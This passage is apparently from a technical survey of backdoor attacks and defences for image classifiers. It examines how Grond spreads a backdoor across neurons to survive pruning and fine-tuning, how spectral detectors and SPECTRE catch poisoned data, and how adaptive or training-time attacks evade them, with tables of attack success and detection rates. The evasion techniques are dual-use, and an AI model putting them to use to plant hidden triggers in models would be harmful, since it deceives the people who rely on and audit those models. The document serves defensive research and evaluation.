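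The trigger should also reduce the changes to the weights that the backdoor needs, because it resembles features that the network already uses for the target class. The attacker adds the same faint perturbation to every picture, having optimised it on a separate clean model to move pictures towards that class. The attacker poisons only pictures of the target class and leaves their labels correct. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes, so poisoning 5% of the training set means poisoning half of the target class.

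Here are the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Repair | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoning | ASR, 0.5% poisoning | ASR, 1% poisoning | ASR, 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.43 | 92.91 | 93.51 | 98.04 |
| Fine-pruning | 93.09 | 90.96 | 96.32 | 99.73 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 91.43 | 84.04 | 91.48 | 94.01 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 93.29 | 86.82 | 87.56 | 87.89 |
| Pruning after unlearning and relearning | 91.83 | 84.63 | 94.87 | 85.22 |
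| Plain fine-tuning | 91.75 | 82.96 | 85.52 | 94.28 |
| FT-SAM | 92.02 | 76.92 | 79.17 | 80.07 |
| Fine-tuning against worst-case perturbations (I-BAU) | 90.39 | 79.68 | 91.34 | 93.92 |
| Fine-tuning that shifts the features (FST) | 93.27 | 92.71 | 96.59 | 99.92 |
| Fine-tuning with a recovered trigger | 91.88 | 91.83 | 88.69 | 99.00 |

The lowest ASR at 5% poisoning is 80.07%, compared with 23.98% for Narcissus, the best of the earlier attacks in the table. It is not very surprising that the backdoor survives channel Lipschitz pruning, because the attacker trains against nearly the same score. Its survival against the other eight defenses is better evidence that it is actually spread across many neurons and not just hidden from one measurement. However, these defenders had clean data amounting to at most 5% of the training set, and Schneider and colleagues needed about 40% to remove their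 backdoor.

To measure the effect of suppressing prominent neurons, Xu and Koffas trained the same backdoor without suppression. On the ResNet18, channel Lipschitz pruning then cut the ASR to 3.97%, compared with 87.89% with suppression, and FT-SAM cut it to 51.77%, compared with 80.07%. On InceptionNeXt, suppression made no difference to the ASR after pruning (about 97% either way) but raised the ASR after FT-SAM from 2.37% to 92.02%. Suppression therefore improves persistence, but which repair it helps against depends on the network.

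The trigger is just as necessary. With random noise as the trigger, the model didn't learn the backdoor (1.28% ASR before any repair). Perturbations optimised separately for each picture reached 69.33%, and FT-SAM cut that to 24.56%. Xu and Koffas also used a tiny photograph of a car as the trigger. That backdoor survived channel Lipschitz pruning well, but FT-SAM cut its ASR to between 7% and 31%, depending on which pictures they poisoned and how they labelled them.

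Adding suppression to the earlier attacks also helped them survive adversarial neuron pruning, but the gains were small for WaNet, IAD and BppAttack. This fits the paper's conjecture that faint triggers have to rely on prominent features. If so, an attacker who wants an ordinary faint trigger still has to accept conspicuous neurons. Grond partly avoids this by using features from the target class.

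### What it costs in clean accuracy

A clean ResNet18 in the same study had a clean accuracy of 94.76%. The Grond model in the table is 1.33 points lower, but Xu and Koffas also report 93.84% and 94.16% for Grond at the same poisoning rate in other experiments. Grond therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 0.6 to 1.3 points, and accuracy varied by about as much between Grond models. Tajalli and colleagues trained Grond again in 2026 and found no drop on CIFAR-10, with 94.7% for both the clean and the backdoored model.

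Suppression itself seems to account for little of the loss in clean accuracy. Without it, ResNet18 scored 93.86%, only 0.43 points higher, and the difference on InceptionNeXt was 0.75 points. Few buyers have the baseline or the test images to notice such a small loss.

### Whether detectors find it

Xu and Koffas trained 20 Grond models at each poisoning rate and ran five detectors on them. The table gives the number of models that each detector identified as backdoored:

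| Detector | 0.5% poisoning | 1% poisoning | 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Tabor | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| FeatureRE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unicorn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 | 5 | 3 |

These detection rates are low, but 20 models is a small sample. A detector that finds none of 20 could still have a true detection rate of about 14%, and one that finds five could have a rate anywhere from 9% to 49%. Xu and Koffas give no false-positive rates, so we don't know how well the detectors distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. They note that Unicorn tends to report every class as a backdoor target, even in clean models, which makes its row of zeros hard to interpret.

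All five detectors use trigger inversion, which searches for a trigger in either the images or the network's features. None of them is a neuron-level detector, and Xu and Koffas didn't run them on models without suppression, so Grond might escape them because of its trigger rather than the spreading. Channel Lipschitz pruning provides more direct evidence that spreading hides the backdoor. In the network's last group of layers, it identified a few neurons relevant to an ordinary patch backdoor but none for Grond.

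The two input detectors, Scale-up and IBD-PSC, try to recognise triggered pictures as they arrive. At their normal settings, IBD-PSC caught none of Grond's triggered pictures and Scale-up caught at most 24%. However, at a poisoning rate of 1%, IBD-PSC had an AUC of 0.06, where guessing would give 0.5. Its scores therefore separated triggered pictures from clean ones very well, but in the opposite direction from the one its designers expected. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of about 0.94 (and about 0.89 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%). A defender would have to know to do that, or else watch for abnormal scores in both directions and accept more false alarms.

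### Poisoning rate, and a defender with the training data

The last of the 17 defences, CT, assumes the defender has the full training set and can train models on it. CT trains a model on the suspect data mixed with clean pictures that have random labels, which keeps the model from learning the ordinary connection between pictures and labels. The clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so the model can still learn to link the trigger to the attacker's label. CT therefore flags any training picture whose given label the model still predicts.

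Combining CT's results with the repairs shows what the attacker gains and loses by poisoning more data:

| | 0.5% poisoning | 1% poisoning | 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before repair | 94.36% | 94.26% | 93.43% |
| Mean ASR after the five kinds of fine-tuning | 84.82% | 88.26% | 93.44% |
| Lowest ASR after any of the nine repairs | 76.92% | 79.17% | 80.07% |
| Poisoned pictures that CT found | 90 of 250 | 208 of 500 | 2,499 of 2,500 |
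| Clean pictures that CT wrongly flagged | 6,738 (13.5%) | 6,690 (13.5%) | 671 (1.4%) |

Increasing the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 5% raises the mean ASR after fine-tuning by almost nine points. It also lowers clean accuracy by about one point and lets CT detect nearly every poisoned picture. This is the trade-off the intuition predicts, within a single attack. But the extra poison helps the attacker very little if the defender picks the most effective repair, because the lowest ASR rises by only three points.

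The loss of stealth is also abrupt. At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, CT found only 115 of 1,250 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the clean ones, so it was more likely to flag a clean picture than a poisoned one. Between 2.5% and 5%, it went from useless to almost perfect. On BadNets, CT found all 250 poisoned pictures at a rate of 0.5%, with five false alarms. Xu and Koffas think CT detects Grond poorly because the trigger resembles ordinary features of the target class, which the random labels disrupt. That doesn't explain why CT succeeds at 5%, but perhaps the link between trigger and label survives once half of the class carries the trigger.

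This probably matters little to Grond's attacker in the setting that Xu and Koffas describe, where the victim receives a finished model and never sees the training data. CT also trains its own model without suppressing any neurons, so it tests how well the trigger hides in the data and has little bearing on spreading the backdoor across neurons. Like CT, spectral detectors need the poisoned examples. The result is more relevant to a customer who can demand a supplier's dataset for an audit.

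An attacker who can only poison data has to spread the backdoor without controlling the training. Xu and Koffas tried to do this by also adding correctly labelled pictures with the trigger to the other classes, to weaken the link between trigger and target. Their best version had an ASR of 90.78%, but channel Lipschitz pruning cut it to 5.84%. At least in this attempt, combining persistence with stealth depended on access to training.

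### Tests aimed at Grond

Xu and Koffas also designed defences specifically against Grond. In the most demanding one, the defender has the actual trigger and uses it to calculate every neuron's TAC, then deletes the neurons with the highest values. This had removed all ten earlier backdoors with little loss of clean accuracy. With Grond, deleting high-TAC neurons lowered clean accuracy as well, so even a defender who knows the trigger can't fully separate the backdoor from the ordinary task this way. Because no real defender would have that advantage, this is the best evidence that the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary classification.

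Another test added noise to the parameters that rescale each channel's output. At the strongest setting, Grond's clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30%, but its ASR rose from 98.04% to 99.74%. A clean model lost even more accuracy, so adding this noise is a poor way to repair a model.

Because the trigger is an adversarial perturbation, adversarial training is an obvious defense to try. On the ResNet18, it reduced the ASR from 98.04% to 89.69% and clean accuracy from 93.43% to 88.56%. On DenseNet121, the ASR fell from 81.07% to 64.30%. Xu and Koffas's conclusion that adversarial training doesn't lower the ASR is therefore too strong. Even on DenseNet121, though, the reduction wasn't worth the loss of 5.7 points of clean accuracy.

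### Would the trigger fool a clean model?

Shen and colleagues showed for text that a high ASR is weak evidence of a backdoor if the same trigger also works on clean models. This concern applies particularly to Grond, because its attacker optimises the trigger on a clean model to push images into the target class. Xu and Koffas don't report the trigger's ASR on clean models, so readers can't subtract that baseline from their figures.

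There is some indirect evidence of how little the trigger does without a backdoor on CIFAR-10. AdvDoor uses the same trigger and target class as Grond, and FT-SAM cut its ASR to 1.23% in a ResNet18 that kept a clean accuracy of 92.18%. The trigger apparently has very little effect on that network once the backdoor is gone. Tajalli and colleagues also poisoned 0.3% of Imagenette, a small set of ImageNet pictures, but the resulting Grond model had an ASR of only 1.81%. Neither network is a clean model, and repair might also make a network a little less sensitive to perturbations, but both results suggest that the trigger would have an ASR of a few percent on a clean model. If that is right, most of Grond's ASR on CIFAR-10 comes from a backdoor that the network learned.

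On ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10, Grond's ASR was 95.05% after FT-SAM, 87.75% after I-BAU and 93.83% after channel Lipschitz pruning. AdvDoor, which uses no suppression, had 98.90%, 61.31% and 100%. Suppression therefore adds about five points to the average ASR, much less than on CIFAR-10. AdvDoor also survives all three repairs by the 60% rule, so the finding that every earlier attack fails against at least one defense doesn't hold for the repairs tested on this dataset. Either the backdoor is naturally hard to remove from the network used here or the trigger also works on clean versions of that network. Deciding between these explanations would require the trigger's ASR on a clean network, which is missing.

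### Other networks and other labels

Grond is less robust outside the main experiments. On DenseNet121, FT-SAM cut its ASR to 16.91% or 23.88%, depending on which network the attacker had used to create the trigger, and I-BAU cut it to about half. On VGG16, the ASR after I-BAU was 76.51% when the trigger came from a VGG16 but only 14.53% when it came from a ResNet18. On a small InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM cut the ASR to 2.17% when the trigger came from a ResNet18. By Xu and Koffas's own standard, Grond also fails against some repairs on some networks, and the attacker does better with a trigger made for the right network.

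The attack worked well on transformers, a newer type of image network, including some with around 300 million parameters. Transformers lack the kind of channels that Zheng and colleagues score, so Xu and Koffas instead suppressed attention heads, the units that relate parts of the picture to each other. ASR stayed above 85% after all three kinds of fine-tuning they tried. Xu and Koffas suggest that a backdoor is easier to hide in a larger model, which agrees with Reese and colleagues' argument about spare capacity. However, the trigger was twice as strong as in the main ResNet18 experiments, so model size may not fully explain the result.

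An attacker who controls training could also relabel pictures from any class, and Xu and Koffas found that this raised the initial ASR to 100%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, FT-SAM then removed the backdoor entirely. At 0.5%, the same attack kept an ASR of 99.04% after FT-SAM, and clean accuracy was 2.75 points higher than at 5%. In this case, heavier poisoning made the backdoor less persistent and the model less accurate, so strengthening a backdoor doesn't reliably make it more persistent.

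### Later measurements

*SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, cites earlier work that classes Grond as stealthy in images, features and weights. Tajalli and colleagues got weaker results. Grond was the most balanced of their ten attacks, but in its worst space its traces were still around the 42nd percentile. Its ASR was also lower than in the original experiments. On CIFAR-10, they got 92.9% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 76.6% at 0.3%, where Xu and Koffas had 90.10%. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, Grond's ASR never exceeded about 60%.

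They also ran ten defences, including *BAN*, against their collection of attacks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. After they allowed for the dataset and the initial ASR, the outcomes of pruning and repair were most closely associated with the traces an attack left in the weights. This supports the link between persistence and stealth, at least as a tendency across attacks, but the support isn't independent because two of Grond's four creators, Xu and Picek, also co-wrote this study.

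Their figures also suggest a possible way to detect Grond. In the clean ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, the highest channel Lipschitz bound was 6.09. Most of the backdoored models had a higher maximum, up to 17.8 for DFBA, but Grond's was only 3.60 because suppression had made its weights more even than those of a clean network. Channel Lipschitz pruning looks only for high bounds and would miss this, but a test for unusually low ones might catch it. The defender would need several clean models to learn what is normal, and the test wouldn't work everywhere, since on Tiny ImageNet the maximum was 4.33 for Grond and 4.19 for the clean model.

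## Detecting backdoors from the statistics of internal features

Grond hides a backdoor from detectors that score channels one at a time. A detector can also check whether the images of one class form two groups in the feature space of a whole layer. This check should work regardless of how many neurons contribute to the gap between the groups.

### The spectral method

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed an early and much-used detector of this kind. The defender holds the training data, which may contain poisoned examples, and trains a network on all of it. For each class, the defender then does the following:

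1. Run every example with that label through the network and record its features $R(x_i)$, the activations of a late layer.
2. Subtract the class average $\bar R$ from each feature vector.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has those vectors as its rows.
4. Score each example by $\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
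5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have added.

Finally, the defender trains a new network on the remaining data. The method discards clean pictures too, because it removes the same number from every class. If the defender allows for 150 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, the method removes 225 from each of the ten classes, or about 4.5% of the data.

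Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with very small triggers, some a single pixel. They added mislabelled pictures amounting to 5% or 10% of the target class. In one run, 500 poisoned pictures produced an ASR of 92%. The method removed all 500, and the retrained network had an ASR of zero. In another run, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained, but the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a clean network. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% throughout.

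The method didn't work on raw pixels, where the trigger's signal was too weak. The network amplifies that signal during training because the trigger predicts the label well, and the poisoned pictures then stand out.

### How much variance a backdoor adds

Suppose a fraction $e$ of a class is poisoned, and that the poisoned examples have the same spread as the clean ones but a mean shifted by a vector $D$. The class average then moves by $eD$. Relative to the new average, the clean examples are centred on $-eD$ and the poisoned ones on $(1-e)D$, so the shift adds this to the covariance:

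$$(1-e)\,e^2DD^\top+e\,(1-e)^2DD^\top=e(1-e)\,DD^\top$$

The added variance lies entirely along $D$ and equals $e(1-e)$ times the squared length of $D$. If $D$ has length 10, the added variance is 9 when $e=0.1$ but only 0.99 when $e=0.01$.

Suppose the natural variance is 4 in every direction. At $e=0.1$, the variance along $D$ is 13, by far the largest. At $e=0.01$ it is 4.99, which is still the largest, but the defender has to estimate the variances from a limited sample. With 5,000 examples and 512 independent, normally distributed features, chance alone raises the largest measured variance to about 7, so the defender can't distinguish the backdoor from sampling noise.

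Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if

$$|D|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{e}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the most that either group varies in any direction. "Works" here means that some cutoff along $v$ leaves less than a fraction $e$ of each group on the wrong side. With $\sigma^2=4$, the shift must have a length of at least 15.5 at $e=0.1$ and 49 at $e=0.01$. This is stricter than necessary. For normally distributed features, a shift of 10 at $e=0.1$ already allows a cutoff that catches about 98% of the poisoned examples and removes about 2% of the clean ones.

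Their measurements fit the derivation. For clean pictures of cats, the three largest singular values were 1,017, 892 and 878. Adding poisoned pictures of cars labelled as cats changed these to 1,884, 1,031 and 914. One large new value appeared at the top, and the old first and second values moved down a place with little change, as expected if the backdoor adds variance along a single direction.

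### Why spreading the shift doesn't hide it

Let $M$ be the matrix of centred features, with singular value decomposition $M=USV^\top$. If $Q$ is a rotation of feature space, then

$$MQ=US\,(Q^\top V)^\top$$

The singular values in $S$ are unchanged. Each singular vector $v$ becomes $Q^\top v$. Since $(mQ)(Q^\top v)=mv$ for every row $m$, each example keeps its score.

Two backdoors with a shift of length 10 can differ in how they spread it across neurons. If the whole shift is in one neuron, that neuron changes by 10, five times its natural standard deviation of 2. If the shift is spread evenly across 512 neurons, each changes by only $10/\sqrt{512}\approx0.44$, less than a quarter of a standard deviation. A neuron-level detector would probably catch the first backdoor and miss the second. The spectral method treats them the same, because both add a variance of 9 along one direction.

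Spreading alone can therefore defeat neuron-level detectors but not spectral ones. To evade a spectral detector, an attacker needs a smaller shift, fewer poisoned examples or a shift that varies between examples. For instance, if the poisoned examples form ten equal groups whose shifts are at right angles to one another, no direction gains more than 1 at $e=0.1$.

In principle, the shift can be tiny, because the last layer will assign triggered pictures to the target class if their features fall where that class's features do. A network that sent them to exactly the same region would have $D=0$ and could still have an ASR of 100%. Only experiments can show whether training ever produces such a network.

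The rotation argument is also exact only for a fixed set of features. Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so an attacker can't simply rotate a layer without changing what the network computes. Training a network to spread its backdoor might lengthen or shorten the shift as a side effect. The shift also differs between pictures and may be small in one layer and large in another. Natural variance differs greatly between directions, so an attacker may gain by moving the shift to a direction the defender doesn't check.

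### WaNet's missing signature

WaNet, which warps pictures slightly, seems at first to contradict this argument. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) trained the network themselves and included randomly warped pictures with correct labels, so that the network would respond only to the chosen warp. On CIFAR-10, the model had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55%. They ran the spectral test on 5,000 clean and 1,172 triggered pictures, and the two groups' scores overlapped completely.

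Nguyen and Tran suggest that earlier attacks had a spectral signature because a few backdoor neurons dominated, and that WaNet has no such neurons. This can't be the explanation on its own, because the rotation argument implies that a shift shared by hundreds of neurons adds as much variance as a shift of the same length in one. Triggered pictures made up 19% of the sample, so a common shift of length 10 would have added a variance of 15.4. WaNet's shift must have been short, varied, or in a direction where it was small compared with the natural variance elsewhere, but the histograms can't show which.

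The premise is also doubtful, because pruning nearly eliminated WaNet in Xu and Koffas's tests. Other researchers found that triggered and clean pictures were separated in feature space. In *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021) trained networks on warped pictures, apparently without the randomly warped ones. Triggered pictures were usually further from clean pictures of the target class than the nearest other class was. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) also saw two clear clusters when they used WaNet purely as a data-poisoning attack. The missing signature may therefore depend more on how Nguyen and Tran trained the network than on the warp itself.

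### Fewer or more varied examples, and SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, tested two of the attacker's options directly. They reduced the number of poisoned pictures, and they varied the trigger by giving each poisoned picture one of two or three coloured pixels, then using all of the pixels together at test time. Some of their results on CIFAR-10, with ASR in per cent:

| Trigger pixels | Poisoned pictures | No defence | Original spectral method | SPECTRE |
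|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

Halving the number of poisoned pictures or varying the trigger was enough to defeat the original method. Halving the number lowered the ASR by only about five points, and varying the trigger did not lower it at all. With 125 poisoned pictures, the defence raised the ASR because it removed clean pictures and left the poisoned ones.

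Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to uneven natural variance. Suppose clean pictures have a variance of 4 along $D$ and 100 along another direction. If the backdoor raises the variance along $D$ to 13, the method still picks the other direction.

SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening the features, or rescaling them so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. The 100 becomes 1, the 13 becomes 3.25, and $D$ is now the top direction. But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and if they compute the covariance from all the data, whitening turns the 13 into 1 as well. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows formally that all directions look alike after ordinary whitening, so the method can find the poisoned one only by luck. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which recovers the mean and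 covariance of the majority even when a minority of the data is corrupt.

It then scores each whitened example $h$ by

$$\tau=\frac{h^\top Q_\alpha h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q_\alpha)},\qquad Q_\alpha=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert-1}\right)$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data. At $\alpha=0$ the score counts all directions equally, and as $\alpha$ grows it comes to depend on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, which gives weight to several of the strongest directions. Against 500 pictures with a one-pixel trigger, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 in the data, and $\alpha=4$ left none.

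Robust estimation made a large difference in practice, though ordinary whitening did better than the theory's worst case. With the three-pixel trigger, the defence removed 153 of the 500 poisoned pictures without whitening, 336 with ordinary whitening and 490 with the robust version. The estimator would need far more data than the 5,000 pictures in each class to handle all 4,096 feature dimensions, so SPECTRE first keeps a smaller number of leading directions. No fixed number worked for every attack, so the defence has to choose one each time.

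### Weakening the link between trigger and label

Qi and colleagues designed two data-poisoning attacks to shrink the shift itself, based on two explanations of why it is usually large. A network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it overwhelms everything else in the picture, or it may learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that doesn't use the picture's ordinary features.

Both attacks therefore include some triggered pictures with their correct labels. The trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the network has to combine it with other features. This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using faint or partial triggers in the training data and a stronger one at test time. Adaptive-Blend mixes a random half of a pattern into each poisoned picture, and Adaptive-Patch gives each picture one of four faint patches. The shift should therefore be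 smaller and more varied.

They compared these attacks with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabelled pictures, about 3% of the target class, and a clean network had an accuracy of 92.0%. All figures are percentages:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | Poison removed by original method | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.5 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
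| Blend | 91.7 | 89.0 | 53.8 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 91.6 | 76.5 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 91.5 | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |

Clean accuracy barely fell, but Adaptive-Blend's ASR was 12.5 points lower than that of Blend, which uses the same pattern. In a separate comparison, Adaptive-Patch had an ASR of 98.8%, only slightly below the 100% for the same patches without the correctly labelled pictures. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison from that simpler version.

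The trade-off is easiest to see when only the number of correctly labelled triggered pictures changes. For Adaptive-Blend, with 150 mislabelled pictures throughout:

| Correctly labelled triggered pictures | ASR before defence (%) | Poison removed by SPECTRE (%) | ASR after SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 86.5 | 45.3 | 29.2 |
| 100 | 83.9 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| 150 | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
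| 200 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 78.2 |
| 300 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 57.9 |
| 450 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 62.8 |

Up to 200 pictures, the attacker gives up about 15 points of ASR and in return escapes SPECTRE entirely. Beyond that, ASR keeps falling and there is no stealth left to gain. (The ASR after SPECTRE is sometimes higher than before, so differences of a few points mean little.)

Varying the triggers and making them stronger at test time made the attack more successful and the poisoned training data harder to detect. Without this step, Adaptive-Blend's ASR was 52.1%, and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the poison instead of 6.9%. But a stronger trigger can expose the attack at test time. STRIP, a detector that blends an incoming picture with others and flags it if the prediction stays the same, caught 99.0% of Adaptive-Patch's test pictures. With a fainter pair of patches, it caught 35.0%, but the ASR fell from 97.5%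 to 59.7%.

The adaptive attacks often lost more of their success rate outside the main experiment. On Imagenette, Adaptive-Blend had an ASR of 60.8%, compared with 93.1% for Blend. On traffic signs, Adaptive-Patch's ASR fell to 63.1%, and the original spectral method still removed 74.4% of its poison. On a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the spectral method removed more than half of the poison from both attacks, while SPECTRE, supposedly the stronger defence, removed none.

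The attacks also depend on keeping the number of mislabelled pictures low. When Qi and colleagues raised it to 1,000, detection improved markedly, as the $e(1-e)$ term would suggest. But a low number isn't sufficient, since SPECTRE removed 84.0% of the poison from an ordinary Blend attack with only 50 poisoned pictures. Even in the successful attacks, a linear classifier given the true labels of the poisoned pictures could partly separate them from the clean ones. Still, Adaptive-Patch left the smallest feature-space traces in Tajalli and colleagues' comparison, so the reduction seems real. Smaller traces don't make a backdoor persistent, at least for Adaptive-Blend, which one of Xu and Koffas's repairs nearly eliminated.

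### When the attacker controls training

A supply-chain attacker can reduce the shift more directly. Xia and colleagues added a training penalty for differences between the features of triggered and clean images at three layers. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 90.2% and ASR from 99.3% to 99.2%.

The F1 scores of three feature-based detectors, including the spectral method, fell from 90–100% to 60–70%. F1 combines the share of poisoned pictures that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. When half the pictures are poisoned, as in some of these tests, flagging every picture gives an F1 of 67%. The detectors were therefore close to useless. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point.

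This only worked when the penalty covered several layers. When it covered only the last hidden layer, the spectral method still had an F1 of 98.5% at the earliest layer tested on CIFAR-10. A defender who checks one layer can therefore miss a backdoor that is obvious in another. Neural Cleanse could still recover the patch triggers because it doesn't depend on feature differences.

Xia and colleagues tried to get the same effect through data poisoning, by optimising a trigger on a clean network so that it barely changed the features, but the victim's network, trained from scratch, learned an easier and more visible solution. In *3S-Attack*, Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) built a trigger from features that a clean network already used for the target class, but activation clustering still detected it. They conclude that evading activation clustering without access to training is extremely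 difficult.

That seems too pessimistic, since activation clustering removed none of the poison in Qi and colleagues' two attacks. However, it also removed none from Blend, which SPECTRE caught easily, so evading activation clustering was easy in that test, and the SPECTRE results are stronger evidence. Data poisoners can hide from feature-based detectors, but so far they have usually lost ASR by doing so, while attackers who control training have lost much less.

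### Newer detectors

Robust covariance doesn't reliably detect these attacks, and it also has trouble with distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) plants backdoors in such datasets. The original spectral method failed against them, and SPECTRE separated the poisoned images on some datasets but not on CIFAR-10.

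*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the 2018 method for models that process program code, on which every attack tested could reach an ASR of 100%, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers can too easily train against detectors that cluster features or measure distances between them. Their detector inspects finished models for a form of separation that should survive such training. Xia and colleagues' attacker succeeded by penalising a known measure of distance, so the hardest test for any new statistic is an attacker who adds that statistic to the training objective.

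## How strongly the backdoor is trained in

An attacker who controls training can adjust how strongly the backdoor is trained in by setting the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The evidence is mixed for the expected trade-off, in which stronger training helps a backdoor survive repair but lowers clean accuracy and makes the backdoor easier to detect. Weakly trained backdoors often survive repair better than strong ones, the loss of accuracy depends more on the trigger than on the strength of training, and detectors can miss both very weakly and very strongly trained backdoors.

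### When a backdoor costs no clean accuracy

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows when a model can learn a backdoor without any loss on clean data. The analysis covers tasks with two classes, in which some classifier $h^*$ available to the learner labels every input correctly. The attacker knows $h^*$ and the data distribution. The attacker adds a trigger to examples of one class, relabels them as the other class, and puts them in the training set. The trigger must not change an example's true label. The learner then picks whichever classifier makes the fewest training errors.

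Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers available to the learner and $\mathcal D$ the distribution of ordinary inputs. The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[h(x)=h^*(x)]=1$$

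Here, capacity is the number of extra sets of inputs that the learner could label in any way while staying perfect on ordinary data. Manoj and Blum count only sets that the attacker's triggers can produce. A backdoor with no clean loss is possible if the capacity is at least one and impossible if it is zero.

Suppose each input has two features. The first, $x_1$, lies between 1 and 3 for positive examples and between −3 and −1 for negative ones. The second, $x_2$, is always zero in ordinary data. The sign of $x_1$ is then enough to classify every ordinary input correctly. If the trigger sets $x_2$ to 1, a classifier that uses the sign of $x_1+4x_2$ puts every triggered input in the positive class, because the lowest possible score is $-3+4=1$. The score of an ordinary input is still $x_1$, so clean accuracy stays at 100%. In this example, raising the weight on $x_2$ from 4 to 400 would strengthen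 the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy.

More generally, if ordinary data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least $d-s$. If the data fill a solid convex region, the capacity is zero, because any change to the boundary misclassifies some ordinary inputs.

The attacker needs roughly

$$m\approx\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

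poisoned examples, up to a constant, for an ASR of $1-\varepsilon$ with a failure probability of $\delta$, where $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)$ is a standard measure of how complex the classifiers are. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula. With a large enough training set, the poisoning rate can therefore be tiny.

These results don't apply directly to image networks, which seldom classify everything correctly and whose capacity nobody has measured. The impossibility result also rules out only backdoors that fit the poisoned training set perfectly, so it doesn't cover an attack that loses half a point of accuracy. Manoj and Blum's findings on visibility do match the intuition. A defender who knows which triggers are possible can train the model to resist all of them, and the remaining error can reveal the poison. In trials on MNIST, this error rose with the share of the data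 that was poisoned.

### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

The trigger in the linear example does not reduce clean accuracy because ordinary inputs never contain it. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker, perhaps an annotator hired by the developer, changes only the labels. The trigger therefore has to be a feature that some training pictures already have, such as a certain background colour. Some test pictures have it too, and a model that has learned the backdoor may misclassify them.

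Suppose the attacker relabels a share $p$ of the pictures outside the target class, choosing those that show the feature most strongly. About the same share of test pictures outside that class will show it that strongly. If the model assigns exactly those pictures to the target class, its accuracy falls by up to $0.9p$ in a problem with ten equal classes. This is 4.5 percentage points at $p=5\%$ and 0.09 percentage points at $p=0.1\%$. A real model may learn a rule that covers more or fewer pictures, so the formula is only a rough guide.

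Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* that earlier attacks lost a lot of accuracy this way. FLIP, which chooses false labels so that the model behaves as if it had trained on visibly triggered pictures, often lost more than 8 points on average across six datasets to get its ASR above 50%. CIB attacks models that give each picture several labels. It lowered mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure for that task, by about 2 points overall and by about 20 for the class under attack.

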